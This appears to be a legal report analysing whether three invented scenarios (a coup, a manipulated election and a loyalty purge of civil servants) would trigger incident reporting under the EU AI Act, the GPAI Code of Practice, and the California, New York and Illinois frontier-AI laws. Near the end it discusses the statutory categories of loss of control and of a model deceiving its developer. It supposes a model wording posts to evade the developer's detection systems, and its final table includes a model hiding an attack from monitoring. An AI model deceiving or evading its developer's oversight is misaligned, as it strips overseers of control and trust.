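The GDPR applies more directly in the purge case. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, unless a listed exception applies. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive even if they reveal a protected characteristic only by deduction, and in a 2023 case about Meta it added that the deduction need not be correct or be the controller's aim. A score that ranks people by their attitude to a new government therefore counts as revealing political opinions even when it is wrong. The government would have a weak defence if it argued that it measured loyalty to the state and never asked how anyone voted.

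The exceptions are a bigger problem. One allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest on the basis of national law, provided that the law is proportionate, respects the essence of the right to data protection and includes suitable safeguards. A new government with a majority can pass such a law in a week and call it a measure against infiltration. Reading 200,000 people's messages to find the disloyal ones would probably fail the proportionality test, but only a court could settle that. The government might also claim that the processing concerns national security and so falls outside EU law. The Court of Justice reads that exclusion narrowly, and held in a 2021 Latvian case that an activity doesn't qualify merely because it is characteristic of the state. But the claim is stronger if the security service does the scoring itself.

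Officials could say that people made the 12,000 dismissals, which would put the dismissals outside the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The Court's 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, helps those dismissed. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Reviewing 12,000 dismissals at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours, so a government that finished in an afternoon would have trouble showing that anyone had reviewed them.

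Anti-discrimination law covers little of a loyalty purge. Directive 2000/78 bans discrimination at work, including in dismissals and in the public sector, on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The Court of Justice has held that "belief" does not include political belief, most explicitly in a 2022 Belgian headscarf case, partly because the Charter lists "religion or belief" and "political or any other opinion" as separate grounds. The directive would still apply if the scoring system treated membership of a religious minority as a sign of disloyalty, or marked down older staff. The European Commission won an age-discrimination case against Hungary in 2012, after the country abruptly lowered the retirement age of judges, prosecutors and notaries from 70 to 62.

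Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds of political opinion. Like the rest of the Charter, it binds member states only when they are implementing Union law, and national law generally governs the dismissal of civil servants. The GDPR brings the scoring within Union law, so Article 21 can apply to the scoring. It is uncertain whether Article 21 also applies to dismissals based on the scores. A cautious court would apply it only to the data processing. That would be enough for point (c), but it would not cover the dismissals, which are the purpose of the scoring.

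Among the AI Act's prohibitions, the one on social scoring fits best. It applies when an AI system evaluates people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or their known or predicted personal characteristics, and the score leads to unfavourable treatment. That treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one that produced the data, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. Work messages are not obviously unrelated to a dismissal from work, but private messages would be. Dismissing someone for a sarcastic remark about a minister looks disproportionate in either case. The government would answer that it was assessing staff, as every employer does, and the main question would then be whether it can legitimately assess their loyalty to the people in power.

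The ban on emotion recognition at work almost certainly does not cover a program that reads the words of an email, because the program uses no biometric data. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an emotion recognition system infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data", such as faces, voices or ways of typing. The workplace ban mentions only emotions, and the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices apply the same biometric limit to it. The ban on sorting people by political opinion does not apply either, since it also concerns biometric categorisation. A government would probably break the emotion ban if it analysed recorded calls for resentment in officials' voices, but not if it read transcripts of the same calls.

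The remaining requirement is a link to an incident or malfunction. The Commission's draft leads to a strange result here because it treats misclassification as an incident. If the system mistook 500 supporters of the government for opponents, the provider would have an incident that led to 500 unlawful dismissals. The system correctly identified the other 11,500 people as disliking the government, so in their cases it worked as intended and there was no such incident.

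The examples in the European Commission's draft count against this result, however. In one, an AI system rations electricity using a proxy for household income and so systematically cuts off poorer districts. In another, a tool infers genetic conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises the customers' insurance premiums without their consent. Neither system seems to be failing at its task, and in both the incident appears to be the unlawful result. The insurance tool also closely resembles the loyalty scorer, because it infers a sensitive trait from data that people produced for another purpose and then penalises them for that trait. On that reading, the purge case satisfies all four premises unless the government's new statute survives in court.

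### The ministers' detention

In the coup case, officers hold ministers for two days without any legal basis. Article 6 of the Charter, which guarantees the right to liberty and security, does not bind the officers because they are not implementing Union law, although the detention plainly violates the idea behind the article.

Other EU rules become relevant if the officers make the detention look legal. EU directives give suspects a written statement of their rights on arrest and access to a lawyer. If the officers laid charges and a sympathetic prosecutor signed them, the ministers would be suspects in criminal proceedings, and refusing them lawyers would infringe these directives. The directives bind public authorities, so whether they applied would depend largely on whether the officers were acting as the state or only pretending to. Holding the ministers in a barracks without any paperwork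 would infringe less EU law than detaining them through formal procedures.

The GDPR also applies, though it seems an incongruous law to use here. To plan the arrests, the officers would have used the ministers' home addresses, routines and security arrangements. They had no lawful ground for processing this data and could hardly claim to be safeguarding national security. They therefore probably infringed an obligation intended to protect fundamental rights, with the model's help. But there is still no incident or malfunction for the provider to report, and the case would also have to meet the Commission's threshold of scale.

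### How many people an infringement must affect

Unlike the other three points, point (c) doesn't contain the word "serious". But the European Commission reasons that the reporting duty exists only for serious incidents, so only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" should be reportable. Its examples are recruitment software that excludes candidates by sex or ethnicity, credit scoring that excludes people with names from a certain region, and biometric identification that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds.

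This reasoning is open to attack because "serious incident" is a defined term, so anything that meets the definition qualifies. Treating the word "serious" in the label as an extra condition adds a requirement that the legislators left out of one point of the definition and put into the other three. A drafter who wanted that requirement could have copied the OECD's definition of a serious incident, which does require a "serious" violation or breach. However, the GDPR alone gives rise to many small infringements, and without some filter an authority would receive a report each time a chatbot gave one person's date of birth wrongly. A court might accept a filter for seriousness but reject the requirement of scale, since wrongly imprisoning even one person because of a bad match is serious.

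The draft does not set a threshold for "a large number of people". Forty thousand voters is a large number, but only half of one percent of an electorate of eight million. The 200,000 civil servants whose messages the government scored would surely be enough. The election case also raises a subtler problem with the phrase "Charter-protected rights". The Charter does not protect the vote in a national election, so the interference to be weighed is with the right to data protection, and a wrong database entry looks less grave if its purpose is ignored. The better view is that an error's consequences count toward its gravity, but a provider looking for a reason not to report could argue otherwise.

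Scale is also a poor measure of a seizure of power because few people hold power. A cabinet has perhaps twenty members. A constitutional court may have nine judges, and a government that used AI to decide which of them to remove would directly affect nine people at most. EU law protects the independence of judges. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that Poland had breached the EU Treaty by lowering the retirement age of its sitting Supreme Court judges. A purge of nine judges would fall below the Commission's threshold if the Commission counted only the judges, but would easily exceed it if the Commission also counted everyone who might need an independent court. The draft does not indicate which count is right.

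### Infringements in several countries

The Commission's draft refers explicitly to the functioning of democratic institutions in one part, on "widespread infringement". Article 3(61) defines this as an act or omission contrary to Union law protecting the interests of individuals that meets a cross-border test. Under limb (a), the act or omission has harmed or is likely to harm the collective interests of people living in at least two member states other than the one where it took place, or where the provider or the infringing deployer is based. Under limb (b), the same operator commits infringements with common features at the same time in at least three member states. The official text, as the European Commission reproduces it, has neither "and" nor "or" between the limbs. The EU's 2017 regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities uses "or" in a very similar definition, and that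 is the more sensible reading.

A provider of a high-risk system has two days, instead of the usual 15, to report a serious incident that is also a widespread infringement. The European Commission says the event must first qualify as a serious incident, so an infringement in ten countries that meets neither point (c) nor any of the other three points is not reportable. Its examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and "the functioning of democratic institutions", so harm to democratic institutions can shorten the deadline for a report but does not by itself make an event reportable.

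A takeover of one country will usually fail the cross-border test, since its victims mostly live there. The election case has some ways round this:

- If the 40,000 voters include citizens who live abroad, in France and Spain for example, the errors harm people in two other member states. Nothing in the definition requires them to be numerous.
- If the election is to the European Parliament, wrong results in one country affect a legislature that represents all of them.
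- If one company sells the same roll-cleaning software to three governments and it makes the same mistakes in all three, limb (b) applies, because the Act counts providers as operators.

None of these helps with the general-purpose model behind the false accounts. The most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting template, and *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary published by the law firm network act legal, gives the reporting limits as 15 days for infringements of fundamental rights and two days for disrupted infrastructure.

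### Judging legality before a court does

An infringement is a legal conclusion, unlike a death or a burnt-out substation, which an engineer can confirm. Companies object that point (c) makes them reach that conclusion within days, when a court might need years. The difficulty is worse when the suspected infringer is the customer. In the purge case, a software company would have to decide that its client, a government, was breaking EU law, perhaps while following a national statute that no court had struck down. The article *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* finds the Act's threshold of seriousness vague beside the OECD's and questions how it could be assessed uniformly. Two providers with the same facts could reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

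The usual reply is that a report doesn't have to prove a breach. Banks have long had to report transactions when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the money is criminal, without having to prove the crime. The AI Act also allows for uncertainty. According to act legal, providers making an initial report give the information they have and record what is missing. The authority then passes reports about fundamental rights to bodies whose staff do know the law.

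This reply has a gap. The banking rules refer to suspicion of the crime itself. Article 73 allows for doubt about causation, by accepting a reasonably likely link, but has no equivalent wording for doubt about whether anyone infringed the law. A provider that is sure its software struck the voters off, but unsure whether that breached the GDPR, can therefore argue that it has no serious incident yet. That argument runs against the duty's purpose of early warning, and an authority would probably reject it, but the text does not rule it out.

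From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of listed high-risk systems will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and notify the market surveillance authority of the results, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The European Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027. If an electoral office had written down how many voters its software might wrongly remove, the later legal judgment would be easier. Failing to carry out the assessment would infringe an obligation meant to protect fundamental rights, but the omission alone would not be a serious incident, because the AI system would not have led to it.

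The objection is strongest in the purge case, where a statute may authorise the scoring, and weakest in the electoral-roll case, where 40,000 eligible people are missing from a list that should by law include them. In either case, a company that reports takes a risk. Under the NIS2 Directive, notification does not in itself increase the notifying organisation's liability. The AI Act's article on serious incidents has no such provision, which gives a provider's lawyers a reason to advise waiting for the court to rule.

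## Who must report in the European Union

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems (Article 73) and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55(1)(c)) to report serious incidents. Other providers have no duty to report, so an event can meet the definition of a serious incident without anyone having to report it. The two duties have different recipients and starting dates.

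### High-risk systems

If a ministry or an electoral office finds that a high-risk system it is using has caused one of the listed harms, the Act requires the following steps.

1. The deployer, here the ministry or electoral office, immediately informs the provider, and after that the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. This duty comes from Article 26(5). A deployer that can't reach the provider takes over the provider's own duty to report.
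2. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where that was, the European Commission suggests using the deployer's place of business.
3. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft guidance treats software updates, overwritten training data and edited logs as possible alterations.
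4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of the report. It also notifies the Commission, whether or not it has acted.

Under Article 26(5), a law-enforcement authority that uses a high-risk system need not hand over sensitive operational data, meaning data about criminal investigations or prosecutions whose disclosure could jeopardise the proceedings. The exception covers only the data, so a police force would still have to tell the provider that an incident had occurred. Without more information, the provider may be unable to judge whether its system was the cause.

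The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between its AI system and the incident at least reasonably likely. It has at most two days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harms. For a death, a suspected link is enough. For infrastructure, the European Commission advises providers to send an initial report if they can't yet tell after two days whether the disruption is irreversible. A 30-hour outage like the one in the coup case would be over by then. If the network were still down on the third day, the provider would be advised to report, even if engineers restored it in full a week later.

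*Article 73* is less clear about whose knowledge starts the clock. It counts the days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the deployer's knowledge counts for the provider too, a ministry that waits two weeks before telling its supplier leaves the supplier one day to meet the 15-day limit. The more natural reading is that the deployer's knowledge matters only when the deployer is reporting. The Commission's draft doesn't settle this. It mentions only the provider's awareness when it explains the 15-day limit, but its passage on infrastructure refers to "provider/deployer".

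### General-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 does not set a deadline in days.

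The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, and model providers can choose to sign it. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter, on serious incidents, sets separate time limits for different harms. The table compares these limits with those in Article 73.

| Harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Commitment 9) |
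|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not a listed harm | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | 15 days |
| Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

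These time limits apply to the initial report. A signatory then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion that the model disrupted infrastructure is enough to require a report. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in outside sources, such as police and press reports, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report incidents to them. Outside sources matter for seizures of power because a company is more likely to learn of a coup from the news than from its own logs. The deadline still starts only when the company knows that its model was involved.

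Article 3(49) doesn't list cybersecurity breaches, so it has no counterpart to the five-day limit. The Code's examples of these breaches are cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). "Cyberattacks" most naturally includes attacks that use the model, although a company could argue that the Code means only breaches of the company's own security.

The Code is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance by other means, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025. A company outside the Code must still report "without undue delay" but can argue about what that means. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across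 the EU. Using that power could have extended the Code's deadlines to every provider. The legislators explain in a recital that codes of practice "have limited legal effect".

Official guidance on interpreting Commitment 9 is limited. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission issued a reporting form on 4 November 2025 whose fields follow the commitment. In October 2026 it also published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of the neighbouring commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It doesn't seem to have published a comparable study of Commitment 9. According to act legal, the Commission has responded to concerns about liability by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing,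 but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

The AI Office can also request information without waiting for a report. It sent its first formal requests to model providers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set as covering safety, including how providers monitor models already on the market. A company that failed to notice a plot would still have to explain how it looks for one if the Office asked. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as less simple than that. If the answers are inadequate, the Office may evaluate a model itself.

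### The model behind the coup

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The officers' chatbot meets neither condition. The entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components that help to run a network, not programs that attack one. The law-enforcement entry covers tasks such as weighing evidence or predicting reoffending, but not scheduling arrests. The company whose business account the officers used has no duty either, because Article 26 applies only to deployers of high-risk systems.

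An exception arises from Annex III, which lists systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. Officers who asked the model which soldiers were reliable enough to arrest a minister might therefore be using it for a high-risk purpose. The Act would probably still not cover them, because their purpose was military, and they would be unlikely to file a report even if it did.

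Article 55 is the remaining provision that might require a report. The Code's two-day limit for infrastructure doesn't apply because the network recovered, but the cyberattack plausibly falls under the five-day limit. The Code's test is whether the model was involved in the harm, which is easier to establish than a malfunction. However, because the Code implements Article 55, a provider could object that it covers only serious incidents as the Act defines them, and this event may not be one. The objection has some force, but a signatory that relied on the Code to show compliance would find it hard to justify ignoring one of its deadlines.

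Whether Article 55 applies also depends on which model the officers used. If they drafted their orders and wrote the attack code with a model that was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations and not designated by the Commission, its provider would not have to report anything under either article.

### The voter-roll tool and the false accounts

Point 8(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output people don't encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign. "Intended" refers to the purpose the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

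The company that sells roll-cleaning software intends it to find duplicates, dead voters and people who have moved. That purpose is administrative, so the tool is probably not high-risk, even if its errors decide the election. No other entry in Annex III fits better. The entry on public services covers eligibility for essential benefits and services, which do not include voting. There is a fairly strong case that deleting 40,000 voters from the roll is a serious incident, but it would probably go unreported because the software that caused it is not classed as high-risk.

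The answer changes if officials adapt the tool to remove opposition voters. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. Removing voters to win an election is an attempt to influence its outcome, and a voter turned away at the polls has arguably encountered the tool's output directly. The officials would then be the provider and would have to report. The company that sold the software would no longer be the provider, but it would generally have to cooperate with the officials.

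The false accounts fit point 8(b) much better, since they are meant to change how people vote and voters read what they post. But the chatbot's developer didn't market it for that, so Article 25 would again make the officials the provider. Under the same article, the original provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in a chatbot's terms of use might be enough. If a company instead sold a tool for running persuasive local accounts, it would be the provider of a high-risk system.

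The chatbot's developer would still have a separate duty under Article 55 as the provider of the underlying model. If the accounts infringed an EU rule meant to protect fundamental rights, which is doubtful, the developer would have 15 days to report under the Code.

### The loyalty scorer

The purge tool is the easiest to classify. Point 4 of Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate people's behaviour at work, and systems for deciding on promotion and dismissal. The European Commission also lists the management of workers among its high-risk uses. A ministry would gain little by objecting that point 4 refers to ending "contractual" relationships while many civil servants are appointed. Monitoring behaviour is enough by itself, and the rest of the entry refers to work-related relationships in general.

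The provider also could not use the exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. That exemption never covers systems that profile individuals, and scoring 200,000 people for loyalty is profiling.

The tool remains high-risk even if it also breaks the ban on social scoring. Some entries in Annex III, such as those on biometrics and law enforcement, cover only uses that the law permits, but point 4 has no such condition. The ban itself creates no duty to report, so a prohibited system outside Annex III could lead to a fine, but Article 73 would not require anyone to report the harm it did.

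If a software company sells the tool to the ministry, the company is the provider and the ministry is the deployer. If the ministry has the tool built and uses it under its own name, the ministry is the provider, since the Act's definition includes public authorities. The ministry is also the provider if it sets up an ordinary chatbot to do the scoring. The chatbot's developer might then also have to report under Article 55, but a model far below the 10^25 threshold can read emails for signs of disloyalty.

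### When Article 73 begins to bind

The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems and most of the duties of providers and deployers. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 73, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date the European Commission anticipated in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*.

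But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Article 6 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and until then Article 73 binds nobody. The transitional rule in Article 111(2) supports this. Under that rule, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, including all those in use today, only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date on.

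One objection is that Article 111(2), read literally, would also release high-risk systems from the Act's transparency rules, which already apply and which the legislators almost certainly did not mean to suspend. That weakens the argument from Article 111(2) but not the one from Article 6. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also gives 2 December 2027 as the start of serious-incident reporting for Annex III systems. The deployer's duty in Article 26(5) is in Section 3 and starts on the same day.

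Providers and deployers of high-risk systems already on the market and intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. A recital extends this grace period to later units of the same type and model if the provider lawfully put at least one unit on the market before the cut-off. A company that sold its first loyalty-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore sell unchanged copies to ministries in 2029 with no duty to report serious incidents involving them. Election systems that public authorities already use could likewise be under the grace period during the next European Parliament elections, due in 2029.

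Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until December 2027, Article 55 is the only provision of the Act that could require anyone to report any of the three cases.

### Who supervises whom

The Omnibus also changed who receives some high-risk reports. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems based on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for other systems and for exceptions, which include critical infrastructure and the administration of justice but not employment or elections. A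 model developer that sold a ready-made loyalty scorer or campaign tool would therefore report to the AI Office instead of the national authority.

The AI Office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred. If an American developer had its representative in Ireland and its tool were used in a purge elsewhere, the Irish authority would receive the information first. The Office would probably also have to inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, because most of Article 73 applies to these reports.

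The exclusive powers don't extend to deployers outside the provider's group. A ministry that turns a chatbot into a loyalty scorer becomes the provider of a system built on someone else's model, so supervision probably returns to the national authority. For systems under point 8 of Annex III, which include election tools, member states must assign supervision to their data-protection authority or another body that meets the same independence conditions. This requirement doesn't apply to employment tools.

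Deployers and providers also face different penalties. A deployer that breaks Article 26 faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A provider's failure to report under Article 73 is not on the list of infringements with that maximum, so member states set their own penalties for it. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus allows the higher fines for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including Article 73.

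### The national-security exclusion

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever uses them. The exclusion could cover the purge case if the security service ran the scoring solely to find threats to the state, but probably not if a personnel ministry used the same scores to dismiss staff. It is unlikely to cover the election case. In the coup case, it might exclude the officers' use of the chatbot, but the model provider's duty under Article 55 should still apply because the exclusion refers to AI systems, not general-purpose models.

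### The duty in each case

The table assumes that the event is a serious incident and that the national-security exclusion doesn't apply.

| Case | Party bound | Recipient | Deadline | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup: general-purpose model | Provider of the model, if it has systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 5 days under the Code if the cyberattack counts; otherwise without undue delay | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
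| Election: voter-roll tool as sold | Probably nobody | None | None | Not applicable |
| Election: voter-roll tool that officials adapt to change the result | The officials, as the new provider | National authority for election systems | 15 days; 2 if a widespread infringement | 2 December 2027 for newly adapted tools |
| Election: model behind the false accounts | Provider of the model, if it has systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 15 days under the Code | As in the coup case |
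| Election: the false-account system itself | The officials, as the new provider | National authority for election systems | 15 days; 2 if a widespread infringement | 2 December 2027 for newly adapted systems |
| Purge: tool from a software company | The company; the ministry must inform it | National authority, or the AI Office if the company's group also developed the underlying model | 15 days | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2030 for unchanged designs already on the market |
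| Purge: ministry's own tool or adapted chatbot | The ministry | National authority | 15 days | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2030 for unchanged systems already in use |

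## The critical safety incident in California, New York and Illinois

None of the three invented cases would be a critical safety incident under any of the three state laws if it happened in the United States. These laws have no equivalent of the AI Act's point on fundamental rights and cover only injury, very large property damage and certain kinds of misbehaviour by a model.

The three states use almost the same definition because New York and Illinois adopted California's. New York did so late. The bill its legislators passed in 2025 required reports of "safety incidents", which included any incident that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm (Willkie, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to replace the entire text with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE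 Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that used much of California's wording, including its definition of an incident.

### Four kinds of incident

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), any of the following is a critical safety incident:

1. Stolen or altered weights: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them, "that results in death or bodily injury".
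2. Catastrophic harm: harm that follows from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk.
3. Loss of control: losing control of a frontier model leads to someone's death or bodily injury.
4. Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

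The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the enacted form of SB 315) repeat these four kinds word for word. The definition doesn't require the harm to happen inside the state, so a company could have to report an event in Asia to California.

Stolen weights or loss of control can count as a critical safety incident if one person is injured, even slightly, but the theft or loss of control must cause the injury. Property damage doesn't count for either. In SB 53's chapter protecting employees who raise concerns, however, the definition of a weights incident does include property damage. The California Legislature therefore had the wider wording available and left it out of the companies' reporting duty.

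None of the laws defines "loss of control". The closest wording is in the definition of catastrophic risk, which mentions a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

### What makes a risk catastrophic

Catastrophic harm and deception both depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or deployment, will materially contribute to a harm with all of these features:

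- it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it;
- it arises from a single incident;
- in that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user, or engages in certain conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

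The conduct in the last item is a cyberattack, or anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The list contains no crimes against the state, such as treason or insurrection, and it also omits kidnapping, false imprisonment and election offences. Davis Wright Tremaine includes fraud in its summary of the Illinois definition, but the Act itself has only theft "by false pretense", which means obtaining property by lying. That does not cover obtaining votes by lying, because a vote is not property.

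The requirement that the model act unsupervised applies only to cyberattacks and the listed crimes. If a plotter seriously injured 51 people with a nerve agent made with a model's expert help, the injuries would count as catastrophic harm however closely he supervised the model. If he instead used the model to plan the shooting of the same 51 people, their injuries would not count, because the model would have done the planning under his direction.

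The most natural reading counts deaths and serious injuries together but doesn't combine them with financial losses. An attack that seriously injured 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would therefore meet neither threshold. The words "single incident" may exclude other attacks too. Forty unsupervised cyberattacks over a year, each costing $30 million, would cost $1.2 billion in total, but the laws don't specify whether they would count as one incident or forty. This matters because attempts to seize power often take months.

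Property can be "tangible or intangible", so erased bank records could count. Falls in share value are expressly excluded, so a coup that halved the stock market would not meet the threshold through that loss. The exclusion also suggests that some other financial losses can count, since drafters concerned only with physical damage would have had little reason to mention share prices. A developer could still argue that trade lost during a blackout is income nobody ever had, and so is not lost property.

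The definition is ambiguous about when a catastrophic risk "materializes". On the narrow reading, this happens only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of property is lost. On the wider reading, which could expand the definition considerably, it is enough that a model does something that could have had that result and some smaller harm follows. The narrow reading is the better one, because a risk of fifty deaths ordinarily materialises when the deaths occur. The drafters also wrote "materially increased catastrophic risk" for deception, which shows that they could describe danger without harm and chose different words for catastrophic harm. The wider reading has some support, since SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include keeping the authorities promptly informed of emerging risks. A cautious developer might report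 under the wider reading.

The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). It excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The federal exclusion matters most for seizures of power.

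### Who counts as a frontier developer

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents. But in California and Illinois, the attorney general can seek a penalty for a missed report only from a large frontier developer, one with over $500 million in annual revenue.

The threshold of 10^26 operations includes computing used for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. Under California's wording, the developer must have used that much computing power or intend to use it. A contractor who uses a little computing power to adapt somebody else's model for a ministry therefore probably doesn't become a frontier developer, but the company that trained the original model still is one.

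New York and Illinois define "person" to include only individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, so a government that trained its own model would not have to report to them. SB 53's chapter on frontier models doesn't define the word. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, as well as the Empire AI research consortium, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026).

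### The three cases under the definition

Assume that the officers' model in the coup case passes the computing threshold. There is no weights incident, because the officers use a business account without touching the model's weights, and nobody gets hurt. The lack of injuries also rules out a loss-of-control incident. Even with injuries, the argument for loss of control would be weak, because the model does what its users tell it to do. The definition of catastrophic risk describes a model that evades control. Here the users evade the developer's rules by violating its terms of use, even if the developer might feel that it has lost control of the model.

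The outage doesn't amount to catastrophic harm either. Nobody is seriously injured, and 30 hours without mobile service probably destroys very little property. The officers also chose the target and ran the attack, which is human supervision in any ordinary sense. Even if a model had locked up the ministers without human involvement, the crime would be kidnapping or false imprisonment, and neither is on the list.

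The remaining category is deception. The officers may well have lied to the developer about who they were and what they wanted, but the definition covers only deceptive techniques that the model uses.

The voter-roll tool in the election case is a specialised program. The laws apply to foundation models, which must be general in their output and adaptable to many different tasks, so the company that made the tool has nothing to report, however many voters the tool removes. The general-purpose model behind the false accounts may well be a frontier model. Its posts deceive voters, but the definition requires deception of the developer, and nobody has lost property or been injured. None of this changes if the officials are choosing the next governor of California, New York or Illinois.

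The election case comes closer to being a critical safety incident if the officials tell the model to word its posts so that the developer's systems for detecting influence campaigns miss them. The model is then arguably using deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's monitoring, outside any evaluation. To report this, the developer must also find that the manner of the deception shows a materially increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. It could reasonably answer that disguising a post about a polling station shows no such increase. On the other hand, a model that helps one customer avoid detection might do the same for someone attacking a power grid. This argument for reporting has some merit, but few company lawyers would raise it unprompted.

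The purge case would not qualify if the government used a simple scoring program, because the definition requires a frontier model. If the government did use a frontier model, the case could reach the $1 billion threshold. In *Loudermill* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that public employees whom the law protects from dismissal without cause have a property interest in their jobs, and the state laws include intangible property. If the 12,000 dismissed civil servants earned more than about $83,000 a year on average, one year's lost pay would exceed $1 billion.

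A court might refuse to import a constitutional concept into a law about AI disasters, but it would not have to decide that question because the conduct falls outside the definition. Reading messages and ranking the people who wrote them is not a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft, and the government supervised the process throughout.

### Changing the facts of the coup case

The table shows what happens if one fact in the coup case changes, and then under two of the possible combinations of changes. It uses the narrow reading of "materialization".

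| Change to the coup case | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier injures a guard | No | The injury did not come from stolen weights or a loss of control |
| The officers stole the model's weights | No | Nobody got hurt |
| The cyberattack ran without human supervision | No | The harm is below both thresholds |
| The damage passes $1 billion | No | The officers supervised the attack |
| The officers stole the weights, and a guard's injury resulted | Yes | Stolen weights, with an injury |
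| The cyberattack ran without supervision and did over $1 billion in damage | Yes | Catastrophic harm |
| The model hid the attack from its developer's monitoring | Probably | Deception requires no injury or damage |

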